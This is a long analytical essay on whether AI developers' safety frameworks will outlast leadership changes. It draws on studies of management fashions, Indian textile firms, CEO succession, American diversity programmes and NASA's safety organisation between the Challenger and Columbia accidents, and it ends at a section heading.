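AI developers published the first safety frameworks in 2023, so the closest comparison in the study is a version of the model that groups techniques into five-year age bands. Techniques under five years old had the lowest risk. At the same level of coverage, the risk was 2.1 times as high between five and ten years, 2.4 times as high between ten and 15, and 3.4 times as high between 15 and 20. It then fell to 1.3 times that of the youngest techniques between 20 and 25 years, and to 1.2 times after 25. Abrahamson and colleagues don't report whether the differences between neighbouring bands are statistically significant, so the individual steps are less reliable than the overall pattern.

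Nearly every technique in the sample survived its first few years, including those that later disappeared, so three years of survival is weak evidence that a practice will last. If safety frameworks followed the same curve, their risk of disappearing would keep rising until about 2041. The low early risk may be an artefact of how the thesaurus grew, in which case young techniques are more fragile than the study suggests.

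The study can't give the chance that a particular developer will drop its framework next year. Its 7.87% figure is for techniques with almost no coverage, and it refers to all writing about them stopping. One company can abandon a practice while others keep it and the press still discusses it. The study would also miss a practice that weakened while people still wrote about it, and it might count a renamed practice as one that had disappeared.

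The models also left out changes of leadership, regulation and the growth of a profession, so they can't show whether any of these would lengthen a framework's life. The data stop in 2012. *A Review of the Fads and Fashion Literature for the Digital Age* (Abrahamson and Piazza, 2020) argues that social media and constant internet access have radically changed how practitioners find new practices and how these spread. Fashions could now be shorter than they were in the age of print, but the 579-technique study gives no way to estimate by how much.

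Learning how long people keep up a practice takes a different kind of research, in which someone returns to the same workplaces years later and checks what people still do. Madsen and Stenheim recommend interviews and direct observation inside organisations, and note that few researchers have done this because it is slow and companies are reluctant to let them in.

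## What happened in Indian textile firms when managers left

One team of economists did get this kind of access, to 17 textile firms near Mumbai. In 2008 they began a randomised experiment in which consultants introduced new management practices, and in 2017 they went back to see which ones the firms still used. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) describes both stages. Two of the economists had worked for a global consultancy where people assumed such improvements lasted about three years.

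### What the consultants did

The firms wove cotton fabric and had about 270 employees on average. Families owned and ran all of them. The experiment took place in 20 of their 28 plants. Of these, 14 were treatment plants belonging to 11 firms, and six were control plants belonging to the other six firms.

The consultants promoted 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, covering factory operations, quality, stock, staff and orders. Before the experiment, the plants kept many records but rarely used them. For example, 93% of the treatment plants recorded quality defects, but none had a standard way to analyse the records and act on them.

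All 20 plants got a one-month diagnosis and a list of recommendations. A consultant then spent four more months helping the managers at each treatment plant put the recommendations into practice. The control plants show what happens when a company gets good advice but little help following it.

The main consulting ended in August 2010, and Bloom and colleagues collected data until November 2011. By then output in the treatment firms had risen by 9.4% relative to the control firms. The researchers estimated that the changes added about $325,000 a year to each plant's profits, roughly doubling them.

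### How much was left in 2017

All 17 firms agreed to take part again. A plant's score is the share of the 38 practices that it used.

| | Before (2008) | After (2011) | Return visit (2017) | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment plants | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 40% |
| Control plants | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.32 | About two-thirds |

The treatment plants had gained 0.35 and then lost 0.14, or 40% of that gain. Bloom and colleagues spread this loss over eight years. A plant that loses 6% of its remaining gain each year has about 60% left after eight years (0.94⁸ ≈ 0.61). The same calculation for the control plants gives a loss of about 13% a year.

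Control plants may have lost a larger share because some practices depend on others. A plant can't set sensible stock levels, for instance, unless it records every delivery of yarn. A plant that adopted only a few of the recommendations may have had less reason to keep them. With so few plants, the difference could also be due to chance.

Bloom and colleagues conclude that the gap between the two groups stayed at about 20 percentage points, because the control plants were dropping practices as well. In the table's scores, however, it narrows from 20 points to 14. The 20-point figure for 2017 comes from a regression that adjusts for each plant's score in 2008. The treatment plants started only three points behind, so this adjustment explains about two points of the discrepancy. Most of the rest arises because the control plants lose about 12 points in the regression but only eight in the reported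 scores, a difference Bloom and colleagues don't explain. The regression estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error that puts the gap anywhere from roughly 7 to 32 points. The treatment plants were still ahead in 2017, but it is less certain that their lead was as large as before.

The practices lasted longer than the consultants and researchers had expected. Before the return visit, they had predicted that the treatment plants would score 0.40 on average. But every treatment plant still open in 2017 scored lower than it had in 2011, so none had entered the cycle of continuous improvement that admirers of Toyota describe.

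Plants generally kept the practices that had quickly improved quality or reduced stock, and dropped displays and routines that needed managers' attention every day. All 20 plants that had started to record defects by type were still doing so in 2017, and all ten that had taken up preventive maintenance had kept it. But seven of the 14 plants that had adopted a system for analysing defects and planning a response had dropped it, and seven of the 13 that had started daily meetings about defects had stopped holding them. Plants also quickly took down written procedures from the walls, although workers may have kept following them. Daily meetings about production also needed managers' attention, but 16 of the 19 plants that had started them still held them.

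### Why plants dropped practices

The researchers asked directors and plant managers why they had dropped each practice. The percentages below are shares of all listed practices, including those a plant had never adopted.

| Stated reason | Treatment plants | Control plants | Other plants of the treatment firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new plant manager arrived | 9.9% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Directors had less time for the plant | 3.9% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
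| The firm decided the practice was not worthwhile | 2.9% | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| Total | 16.7% | 10.7% | 6.6% |

In the treatment plants, a new manager was the stated reason for well over half of the practices that were dropped. Directors who had less time were usually busy with other parts of the business, such as finance, marketing or property. These plants also adopted a few new practices after 2011, so their average score fell by 14 points instead of nearly 17.

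The last column covers plants that the treatment firms owned but the consultants did not work in. Directors copied many of the practices to these plants themselves, and the average score there was 0.47 in both 2011 and 2017. New managers seem to have done little damage there. One possible reason, which the researchers did not test, is that the directors had chosen the practices and were still there to explain them to a new manager, while in the treatment plants much of the knowledge left with the old manager.

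In a statistical comparison of plants in the treatment firms, those with a new manager lost about four more of the 38 practices than those without one, a difference of about ten percentage points. In the control firms the difference was small and could easily have been due to chance. Practices that few plants had used before the experiment were also more likely to be dropped. A practice that no plant had used in 2008 was about ten percentage points more likely to be dropped than one that every plant had used.

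These comparisons are all weaker evidence than the experiment itself. The researchers can say that the consulting caused the higher scores because they assigned it at random, but they did not assign new managers that way. A plant in difficulty might lose both its manager and its daily meetings, and an owner who has lost interest in the new methods might replace a manager who insists on them. Bloom and colleagues found no significant link between a plant's 2011 score and whether it later got a new manager, but 28 plants are too few to rule one out. When they adjusted for the 2011 score, the estimated effect of a new manager also shrank to 7.5 points and was no longer significant at the 5% level.

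The reasons directors gave may also be unreliable, because they were explaining decisions up to six years old and it is easier to blame a manager who has left than to admit losing interest. The evidence about directors' time comes only from these interviews. The evidence about uncommon practices doesn't depend on memory, but a practice may be uncommon because it is difficult or not very useful, and firms would then drop it for that reason, whatever their competitors did.

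The evidence on new managers is still fairly persuasive, because the interviews and the statistical comparison support the same conclusion. Bloom and colleagues also cite an experiment in American schools by the economist Roland Fryer, who concluded that gains in school performance later declined mainly because of turnover among head teachers.

### New chief executives and old programmes

Chief executives have more power than middle managers such as plant managers to end a programme, and probably more reason to do so. Leaders become committed to their own earlier decisions, while a newcomer isn't committed to them and needs to show results. Michael Weisbach found in 1995 that companies were more likely to sell a poorly performing acquisition just after a change of chief executive, whether the previous one had been forced out or had left as planned. *CEO Investment Cycles* (Pan, Wang and Weisbach,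 2016) found a similar pattern across companies' investments generally, with chief executives cutting most at the start of their tenure and investing more as it went on.

But boards often replace a chief executive because they want a change of direction, which might then have happened under anyone they appointed. In *Managers with and without Style*, Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) separated departures that had nothing to do with the company's policies from the rest. An earlier version of their research, summarised in *Managers Who Lack Style* (Small, 2011), covered 8,615 American companies between 1990 and 2007 and counted deaths, illnesses and, in some tests, ordinary retirements as unrelated departures. Companies' policies changed no more than usual after these departures, but changed a great deal after others.

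This is a good reason not to assume that every change after a departure was caused by it. But the earlier version measured growth, investment, debt and profitability, and a new chief executive could close a small safety team without affecting any of them.

Quigley and Hambrick (2012), in *When the Former CEO Stays On as Board Chair*, studied 181 chief executive successions at American computer, software and electronics companies between 1994 and 2006. The outgoing chief executive became or remained chair of the board in 51% of them, and was still chair a year later in 39%.

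When the predecessor stayed on as chair, the new chief executive sold fewer businesses and fewer senior executives left than when the predecessor had gone. Shifts in spending on advertising, research and overheads were also about a quarter smaller. But the new chief executive bought as many companies and hired as many senior executives in both cases. Quigley and Hambrick infer that a successor whose predecessor is still chair can add to what the predecessor built but has trouble dismantling it. In the first year after the predecessor gave up the chair, sales of businesses, executive departures and shifts in spending all increased, apparently because successors had been waiting to make these changes.

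Boards that want continuity are more likely to keep the old chief executive as chair, which could produce the same pattern. The pattern remained after Quigley and Hambrick adjusted for earlier performance, whether the predecessor was forced out and whether the successor came from outside. The board's wishes at the time of the succession less easily explain the burst of change when the chair leaves. It made no detectable difference whether the chair had founded the company or owned many of its shares.

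### Social responsibility and safety programmes

These studies examined businesses and executives rather than safety programmes, and none followed a particular programme through a change of chief executive. Research on corporate social responsibility comes closer, because raters score companies every year on things such as how they treat employees and the environment.

Researchers disagree about how much these scores depend on the person in charge. Davidson, Dey and Smith (2019), in *CEO Materialism and Corporate Social Responsibility*, attributed 59% of the variation in scores to the individual chief executive and 23% to the company. Cai, Liu and colleagues, in *ESG management style*, followed executives who moved between companies and found much less personal influence. Differences between companies explained 56% of the variation, and adding the executives' identities raised this only to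 62%. For toxic pollution from factories, the increase was less than one percentage point. When a chief executive has run only one company, their effect is hard to separate statistically from the company's, so much of the disagreement may come from how each method divides the variation between the two.

Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2019), in *CEO tenure and corporate social responsibility performance*, found that American companies scored higher on social responsibility early in a chief executive's tenure than later. If new chief executives routinely cancelled their predecessors' programmes, scores should instead fall when they arrive. The result fits Staw and Epstein's finding on TQM, that chief executives gained from being associated with popular techniques. However, overall scores can miss a lot of replacement, because a company whose new chief executive ends one programme and launches another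 may score as well as before.

Hospitals provide more direct evidence about safety. *Sustained Performance of Cardiac Arrest Prevention in Pediatric Cardiac Intensive Care Units* (Mueller, Bailly and colleagues, 2024) followed 17 hospitals that had taken part in a project that reduced cardiac arrests by 30%. Over the two years of follow-up, the average rate was no higher than during the project, but in five of the hospitals it rose by at least one percentage point.

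The doctor who had championed the project was still active in it at seven of the 12 hospitals that kept their gains and at one of the five that did not. With so few hospitals, that difference could be chance. Training new staff in the methods was more clearly linked to keeping the gains, since seven of the 12 hospitals did it and none of the five did. This result is also tentative because Mueller and colleagues compared answers to 20 questions, and about one in 20 such comparisons would look significant by chance alone.

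Interviews show that a programme can end when its sponsor leaves, and that having several champions can prevent this. *Influences of post-implementation factors on the sustainability, sustainment, and intra-organizational spread* describes a care home that could no longer fund its staff's ideas for improvement after the programme's senior sponsor left. *Champions as catalysts for change*, a study of primary care, describes a case in which one champion's replacement knew less about the new process, but several other champions were there to help and the work continued after some delay.

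A chief executive's influence on safety also seems to depend on the people below. A Canadian study of 54 organisations found that chief executives affected injuries among frontline workers mostly indirectly, through supervisors and the workers themselves, according to OHS Insider's *Study Shows CEOs Indirectly Influence Safety Culture & Worker Injuries*. This makes the losses in the Indian plants easier to understand, because it was the plant manager who had to hold the meetings.

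### What carries over to an AI company

The closest parallel to the Indian firms is an AI company whose founder stays in charge while the people who run its safety work leave, as happened at OpenAI in 2024. In the Indian treatment plants, continued family control did not protect practices that depended on one plant manager. If the parallel holds, a founder's sincere support is not enough to preserve safety practices when the founder is busy raising money and launching products, and the head of safety is the only senior person who knows how the work is done.

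A founder who hands over the company but stays as chair may protect an existing safety team if they value it, though that protection could end when they leave the board. A founder with no interest in safety could, as chair, obstruct a successor who wanted to move money into it from older projects.

Quigley and Hambrick argue that leaders are committed to their past decisions. This suggests that founders who remain chief executive will rarely abolish a programme they started, although Quigley and Hambrick did not study such founders. But Chen and colleagues found lower scores later in a chief executive's tenure, so the programme might decay while the founder still defends it in public.

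The yearly loss of 6% shouldn't be applied to AI companies. The weaving practices raised profits within months, and plants were most likely to keep the ones with the quickest results. Tests for dangerous capabilities don't bring such quick rewards, so they would be easier to drop. On the other hand, outsiders brought the practices to the treatment plants, while AI developers largely designed their own and have published many of them. Developers that drop a practice may therefore have to explain why to journalists or governments, which the weaving firms did not have to do.

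The kinds of practices the plants kept are probably a better guide to AI companies than the rate at which they dropped practices. Every plant that learned to record defects by type went on doing it, but half of those that had begun to analyse the records and plan a response stopped doing so. An AI company could continue to test its models and publish the results long after its senior managers had stopped meeting to decide whether those results should delay a release.

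## Equal opportunity offices and diversity programmes in American companies

The Indian textile firms could drop a practice without anyone outside noticing. American employers could not drop their equal opportunity programmes as easily, because a federal law backed them and a growing profession depended on them for work. In the 1980s the law and the profession kept the programmes going after the government had lost interest in them. But since 2023 courts and the federal government have treated some diversity programmes as possible discrimination, and many companies have cut back.

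### How a vague law produced a new department

In 1961 President Kennedy ordered companies with federal contracts to take "affirmative action" against racial discrimination. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited private employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and in 1965 President Johnson expanded Kennedy's order. But the orders did not define affirmative action and the act did not define discrimination, so employers could not tell how to comply.

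The legal sociologist Lauren Edelman argued in 1992 that this ambiguity left organisations to decide for themselves what the law required, as Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains. An employer with no clear rule to follow can still make a visible effort to comply, for example by opening an office or publishing a policy. Edelman called these responses symbolic structures. Some change how people are hired and promoted, while others only display good intentions.

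Employers did little at first. According to *The Civil Rights Revolution at Work* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2021), most executives in the 1960s thought they only had to stop openly turning away black applicants. Two changes alarmed them. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled against a power company whose employment test excluded many black applicants and tested academic skills the jobs did not need. In 1972 Congress allowed the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, to sue employers itself. Discrimination suits rose from a few hundred a year to about 5,000 by 1980.

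The courts repeatedly changed their rulings on hiring quotas, job tests and many other matters. Personnel journals advised executives to appoint a specialist who could follow the rulings and show a judge that the company was making a good-faith effort. By the end of the 1970s, one researcher counted 33 new anti-discrimination practices in wide use.

Dobbin and Sutton (1998), in *The Strength of a Weak State*, surveyed 279 companies, public agencies and non-profits in California, New Jersey and Virginia and reconstructed when each had opened its various departments between 1955 and 1985. The first equal opportunity offices or officers appeared in 1968, and 40% of the employers had one by 1985, although no law required them to.

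Offices for employee benefits and for health and safety also roughly doubled in number between the mid-1960s and the mid-1980s, after Congress passed equally complicated laws on those subjects. Congress passed no major labour relations law in the 1970s, and there was no general rise in labour relations offices, which deal with unions. Employers were therefore probably not just adding departments of every kind.

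Dobbin and Sutton contrast this with France, where the law was more specific. American law vaguely prohibited discrimination against disabled people, while French law required employers to reserve 3% of jobs for them. A company can check whether it meets a quota by counting employees, so it has little need for an expert who can predict how courts will rule.

### Surviving the cuts of the 1980s

Ronald Reagan became president in 1981 after promising to regulate business less. His administration told the EEOC to bring fewer lawsuits and halved the staff of the office that checked whether federal contractors practised affirmative action. Employers who had opened equal opportunity offices only out of fear of the government now had much less reason to keep them.

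Dobbin and Sutton found that employers went on opening equal opportunity offices after 1980 at about the same rate as before. Hardly any employer closed one in the whole period they studied.

*How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management* (Kelly and Dobbin, 1998) attributes the programmes' survival to the specialists whom employers had hired in the 1970s. They had a professional interest in the programmes and were already inside the companies when enforcement weakened. They developed a new case for their work, arguing that it made companies more efficient.

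Advocates had begun making a business case for equal opportunity measures before Reagan's election. In 1974 an article in the journal *Personnel* argued that rules written to satisfy anti-discrimination law would also help employers put the right people in the right jobs. Consultants later added that a workforce with varied backgrounds would improve design and marketing, and "diversity" gradually replaced "affirmative action" as the usual term. By 1986 the National Association of Manufacturers was describing affirmative action as a business policy that brought in new ideas. When Reagan tried to end enforcement, many business leaders opposed him.

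Unlike Abrahamson's fashion setters, an equal opportunity manager with a permanent job benefits from keeping the practice and finding a new reason for it. The number of people in this position also grew. According to Dobbin and Kalev, the number of personnel experts in the United States grew tenfold between 1960 and 2000, while the labour force grew threefold.

The survey may have missed some closures. Dobbin and Sutton sampled employers that existed in 1985 and asked them about events up to 30 years earlier, and a manager may well not know about an office that closed before they arrived. An office could also survive with very few staff. Edelman found that the average affirmative action office in a company had fewer than two employees, which is why Dobbin and Sutton counted a single officer as an office.

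They also found that an employer's characteristics, such as its size and whether it had a union, predicted adoption less well over time. Across the four kinds of office that the new laws had encouraged, 15 such effects were statistically significant before the laws of the early 1970s, six in the following years and one after 1980. Like Tolbert and Zucker in their study of civil service reform, Dobbin and Sutton interpret this decline as a sign that employers had come to take the offices for granted. But the data include only 41 to 146 adoptions of each kind of office over the whole period, so some of the later effects may have gone undetected because there were too few cases.

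Reagan cut enforcement but left the Civil Rights Act in place. Employees could still sue, and the courts made the law on sexual harassment stricter during his presidency. Equal opportunity offices survived weaker enforcement, which was a milder test than repeal of the law would have been.

### Harassment procedures and the courts

The growth of harassment law shows how a profession can decide what compliance means before any judge does. In *How to Stop Harassment*, Dobbin and Kelly (2007) surveyed 389 American employers by telephone in 1997 about their policies since 1965, and compared the advice in personnel journals with that in law journals.

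Federal courts first accepted in 1976 and 1977 that a supervisor who makes sex a condition of someone's job is breaking the Civil Rights Act. Personnel experts quickly recommended training and grievance procedures, both of which they already knew how to run. They had developed grievance procedures, which let employees complain formally inside the company, for dealing with unions in the 1930s.

Many lawyers disagreed. Courts were holding employers liable for this kind of harassment by supervisors whatever precautions the employers had taken, so a grievance procedure would not protect them. For other kinds, some courts held employers liable only if they had known about the harassment, so a procedure that informed them of it could make them liable. Lawyers mostly advised companies to wait for a complaint, call an attorney and act fast.

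Personnel experts were less careful about the law than lawyers were. Two professors of human resources wrote in 1981 that a grievance procedure could protect an employer, but the appeals court in the case they cited had rejected that argument two years earlier. Dobbin and Kelly found that 43% of personnel articles on harassment mentioned training, compared with 1% of law articles, even though the law articles were nearly five times as long.

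Executives mostly followed the personnel experts' advice. Dobbin and Kelly argue that executives wanted a routine with predictable costs, whereas lawyers offered to handle cases one at a time. Each time a court ruling or a new law seemed to raise the risk of being sued, more companies adopted harassment procedures. Companies that consulted personnel experts were more likely to adopt them, and those that consulted lawyers were less likely. By the late 1990s, 19 out of 20 large employers had a harassment procedure and seven out of ten provided training. More employers had a procedure than offered unpaid maternity leave, which federal law explicitly required.

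Employers had little support from the courts while they were doing this. Edelman and two colleagues searched for federal race and sex discrimination cases in which a grievance procedure came up as a defence:

| Period | Cases | Courts accepted the procedure as at least a partial defence |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1979 | 4 | 0 |
| 1980 to 1986 | 9 | 4 |
| The six years after the Supreme Court's first harassment ruling in 1986 | 36 | 12 |

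By the end of 1993, more than 60% of the employers in Dobbin and Kelly's survey had a harassment procedure. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that employers could use such procedures and training to defend themselves in certain kinds of cases. The personnel experts' claim was wrong when they made it but became partly true after most employers had acted on it.

Edelman thought this was a bad way to make law. She argued that organisations invent symbolic structures, and judges see them repeatedly and eventually treat having one as evidence of obeying the law. A court may then accept a complaints procedure without asking whether employees trust it or whether it prevents harassment. Edelman and her colleagues found that grievance procedures did not reduce the number of complaints employees took to the government.

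The table only partly supports her. Judges accepted the defence in more cases as more employers raised it, but the share of cases in which they accepted it fell from four in nine in the second-to-last period to a third in the last. Neither share is reliable with so few cases. The lower courts do not seem to have been moving steadily towards the employers' view before 1998, so the Supreme Court's decision made a large difference.

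The judges' approach is also partly defensible, because a court has to decide what a responsible employer would do, and the habits of other employers are one of the few guides it has. But if those employers are all following the same unproven advice, the judge learns only that the advice was popular. The same problem could arise if a court had to decide whether an AI developer had taken reasonable care and looked at other developers' published safety frameworks.

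### Programmes that lasted and programmes that worked

Dobbin and Kelly report that employers rarely abandoned harassment procedures once they had them. Low cost is probably one reason. Dobbin and Kalev point out that a company can copy a complaints procedure from a website, and that having one does not interfere with the daily routine of harassers or anyone else. Diversity departments stopped spreading at a much earlier stage because they cost more. Similarly, employers adopted tax-free childcare accounts for parents, which the personnel department could administer, but workplace nurseries never became common.

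A practice can therefore last because it demands little. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly examined which programmes achieved anything by combining a survey of employers' programmes with the workforce figures that companies report to the federal government. They tracked the share of managers who were white women, black women or black men at 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002.

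| Aim of the programme | Examples | Change in who became managers |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce managers' bias | Diversity training; judging managers on diversity | Least effective |
| Reduce the isolation of women and minorities | Mentoring; networking groups | Modest |
| Make someone responsible for results | Diversity staff and committees; affirmative action plans | Broadest increases |

Training, evaluations, networking and mentoring also worked better in workplaces where somebody was responsible for diversity. Some programmes also worked better at federal contractors, which usually had to put a manager in charge of compliance.

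Employers chose their own programmes, and those that appointed diversity staff may already have been more serious about promoting women. But the study had records from the same workplaces over many years, which makes it much stronger evidence than a comparison of companies with and without a programme at a single point in time.

Diversity training was the least effective approach, but it was very popular. *Why Doesn't Diversity Training Work* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2018) reports that 65% of large firms offered it by 2005, and cites hundreds of studies since the 1930s which suggest that anti-bias training does not reduce bias or change behaviour. Two-thirds of human resources specialists said that diversity training had no positive effects, so many of the people running it did not think it worked. But consultants sold it, corporate lawyers had come to recommend it as protection against lawsuits,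 and employees who sued for discrimination asked for it in most settlements.

These findings make the survival of equal opportunity work in the 1980s look less like a success. The specialists kept the work going by renaming it and giving it a business purpose, but a company that appointed someone to meet hiring and promotion goals in 1975 was doing something quite different from one that held an annual training day in 1995. If many companies replaced goals and assigned responsibility with training, the new name concealed a decline in what they actually did. None of these surveys measured how often that happened.

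Enforcement seems to have weakened as well. The federal government checks contractors' hiring and promotion through compliance reviews, and Kalev and Dobbin's *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces* found that reviews begun in the 1980s were less effective than earlier ones. Employers were still opening equal opportunity offices as fast as ever during those years.

### The law turns against the programmes

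Diversity work became more prominent after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis in May 2020. Large companies promised to hire and promote more black employees, and many appointed a chief diversity officer, a senior executive in charge of this work. Some of these executives had small staffs and had held the job for only two or three years when companies began to retreat from diversity work.

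In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* that universities could not consider race as such in admissions. The ruling did not change employment law, but it encouraged people who wanted to challenge companies. Two weeks later 13 Republican state attorneys general wrote to the chief executives of the 100 largest American companies to warn them against racial preferences in hiring and contracting. In June 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a venture capital fund from running a grant competition open only to businesses owned by black women.

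President Trump went much further in January 2025. Executive Order 14173 revoked Johnson's 1965 order, which ended federal contractors' duty to practise affirmative action on race and sex. It also required agencies to make contractors certify that they ran no diversity programmes that broke anti-discrimination law. A company that certifies this falsely risks a claim under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses. In April 2025 another order directed agencies to give low priority to cases like the one the power company had lost in 1971, in which a neutral-looking rule excludes one group more than another.

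In June 2025 the Supreme Court also made it easier for members of majority groups to sue for discrimination. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, it unanimously rejected the extra burden of proof that some lower courts had placed on them. By February 2026 the EEOC was asking a court to make Nike hand over documents for an investigation into whether its diversity programmes had discriminated against white workers. Congress had not changed the relevant part of the Civil Rights Act, but the EEOC was now enforcing it against programmes that employers had set up to comply with it.

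The order of January 2025 did not say which programmes were illegal, so having too many now seemed risky, and a cautious employer might drop even a programme that was probably legal. Vagueness had had the opposite effect in the 1970s, when employers added programmes because they feared having too few. The new risk also weakened the position of the specialists, who had won the argument over harassment procedures by offering executives something that seemed to make a lawsuit less likely. In 2025 a diversity officer had to defend programmes that the company's lawyers might see as grounds for a lawsuit.

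Federal orders cannot explain the whole retreat, because some of it came earlier. The retailer Tractor Supply cut its diversity posts and goals in June 2024 after a conservative activist campaigned against it online. Walmart announced changes that November, after the presidential election. Ten days before Trump took office, Meta told its staff it was ending its main diversity programmes and gave the changing legal and political situation as a reason. These companies may have anticipated the new administration's policy, or they may have wanted to drop the programmes anyway and found a good moment.

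### Ending a programme and renaming it

The announcements covered several different things:

- **Abandonment.** Tractor Supply abolished the posts as well as the goals. Meta closed its diversity team, stopped requiring recruiters to consider a diverse range of candidates, and ended its effort to buy from suppliers with diverse owners.
- **Relabelling.** JPMorgan Chase replaced the word "equity" with "opportunity" in the name of its programme in March 2025 and kept much of the work.
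- **A mixture.** Target ended its racial equity goals in January 2025 and renamed its "supplier diversity" team "supplier engagement". Walmart stopped using the phrase "diversity, equity and inclusion" and also let its centre for racial equity come to an end.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the work continued under the new names. Companies had reason to exaggerate their diversity work in 2020 and to hide it in 2025. A company may stop a mentoring scheme without announcing it, or keep running the scheme after removing the word "diversity" from its annual report. Counting words in company reports or jobs with "diversity" in the title will therefore overstate how much has ended. The companies that made headlines are also a poor guide to what the average employer did, because they were large consumer businesses and technology firms, which activists and journalists watch closely.

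Some companies openly kept their programmes. The board of the retailer Costco defended its diversity programme, and in January 2025 shareholders rejected a proposal for a report on the programme's risks, with more than 98% of votes cast against it. Costco was subject to the same federal law as Target and Walmart, so the law allowed Costco's leaders some choice.

Lawyers could most easily attack numerical goals, grants reserved for one group, and rules about which candidates a recruiter had to consider. Some of these also came closest to what Kalev and colleagues had found effective, which was making someone answerable for results. Harassment procedures and general anti-discrimination policies were much safer, since employers still needed them to defend themselves in court. Legal pressure of this kind may leave a company with the programmes that require the least from its managers.

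The business case for diversity persuaded executives in the 1980s, when accepting it carried little legal risk for employers. By 2025, however, a company could believe that diversity helped it recruit and still decide that the benefit was too uncertain to justify risking a federal investigation. Few companies had good evidence of how much they gained, because they had rarely needed it while the programmes also seemed to offer legal protection.

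The personnel profession survived better than some of its programmes, because specialists who could no longer run a diversity programme could move to other personnel work, such as recruitment or harassment complaints. Being able to move also gives specialists less reason to fight for a particular programme once it becomes dangerous to the company. In the 1980s, by contrast, they had a personal interest in keeping the programmes going.

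Like the Civil Rights Act, a vague legal duty to manage serious risks could give AI developers a reason to employ specialists, in this case in safety. Those specialists would then have a reason to defend the work during a few years of weak enforcement. They could do much less to protect it if a government treated the work itself as illegal. Competition authorities might do so, for example, if several developers agreed to delay their releases until they had all finished the same safety tests.

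## NASA's safety organisation between the two shuttle accidents

Equal opportunity specialists outlasted the government's interest in their work partly because employers still needed them in court. The safety staff of NASA, the American space agency, had less protection. NASA created a new safety office in 1986 after losing the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven. Within ten years it had cut the shuttle workforce and undone some of its reforms. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven.

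Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, after a rubber O-ring sealing a joint in one of its rocket boosters failed and let hot gas escape. Columbia reached orbit, but a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. When the shuttle returned to Earth 16 days later, superheated air entered the wing and melted its aluminium structure. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives NASA's history and organisation as much weight as the foam in explaining the accident.

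### The reforms after Challenger

A presidential commission led by William Rogers investigated the first accident and called NASA's safety system "silent". The evening before the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer had recommended a delay because of the cold. They argued their case in a telephone conference of 34 people, which included no safety staff because nobody had thought to invite them.

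The commission wanted a safety office at headquarters with direct authority over safety work throughout NASA, enough staff, and independence from the programmes it oversaw. NASA created the office in July 1986. It also moved management of the shuttle from the Johnson Space Center in Houston to headquarters in Washington, and did not fly the shuttle again until September 1988. But the head of the new office could only set policy and give advice, and safety staff at the space centres still reported to the centres' directors.

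NASA's safety staff got most of their money from the programmes they checked. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, criticised this in 1990 and called for central funding, but NASA never introduced it. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, each programme in effect bought safety services from a centre, and its budget affected how much it could buy. A safety team at an AI company would be in the same position if the product group paid for it.

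By 2003 the shuttle's programme manager, who was responsible for its overall safety, had a safety staff of one. An official at Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters, and had to give an independent assessment of his own work. NASA's list of critical items included 4,222 whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of these so that it could fly with parts it could not redesign or replace. It had left more than 36% of the waivers, or over 1,100, unreviewed for ten years.

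In 2002, NASA's formal structure included a safety office, a safety review before each launch and a certificate of readiness signed by the safety office. These safeguards were weak, partly because they had decayed and partly because NASA had created the office in 1986 without the authority or independent funding that the commission had wanted.

### Budget cuts, TQM and a deadline

In early 1991, less than three years after the shuttle returned to flight, NASA announced it would cut the shuttle's costs by 3 to 5% a year for five years. One reason was a belief that it had overreacted to the Rogers Commission and built a bloated safety programme. The second part of the board's report, *Why The Accident Occurred*, estimates that the shuttle budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power in the decade before the Columbia accident, compared with 13% for NASA as a whole.

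| People working on the shuttle | 1993 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors' employees | 26,310 | 15,744 | −40% |
| NASA employees | 3,781 | 1,718 | −55% |
| of whom at headquarters | 120 | 12 | −90% |
| of whom at Kennedy Space Center, the launch site | 1,373 | 615 | −55% |

These figures cover everyone who worked on the shuttle, so they don't show how many safety jobs were lost. The board found that one person could hold several safety posts, so job titles hid the shortage of safety staff.

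Daniel Goldin, who took over NASA in 1992, advocated total quality management and the ideas of W. Edwards Deming, the quality expert whom NBC's programme had made famous. He took from Deming the principles that headquarters should set strategy and leave operations to the units, and that the people who do the work should be responsible for its quality. On this view, separate checks were unnecessary and sometimes harmful. NASA also brought its inspections into line with ISO 9000, a set of quality standards common in ordinary industry, and cut mandatory inspection points by more than half.

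A management fashion thus helped justify removing safeguards that NASA had built up over many years. The board doubted whether the fashion's principles suited a government agency. They also seem a poor fit for the shuttle, because managers of a factory that makes thousands of identical parts soon learn whether workers are catching defects, but NASA flew only a few missions a year.

In 1996 Goldin moved management of the shuttle back to Johnson, which reversed one of the main reforms. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the shuttle programme at headquarters, argued that the move was a safety issue and resigned when Goldin went ahead. That year NASA also contracted out most of the shuttle's operations and much of the safety work to a single company. Goldin's arrival probably sped up the decline but did not start it, because NASA had announced the first cuts more than a year before he came.

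Schedule pressure increased after 2001, when the International Space Station was $4 billion over its projected budget. The White House put NASA on probation, and NASA planned to complete the core of the station by launching a section called Node 2 on 19 February 2004. A delay to any shuttle flight, even one unrelated to the station, now threatened that date.

### How safe flights came to count as proof of safety

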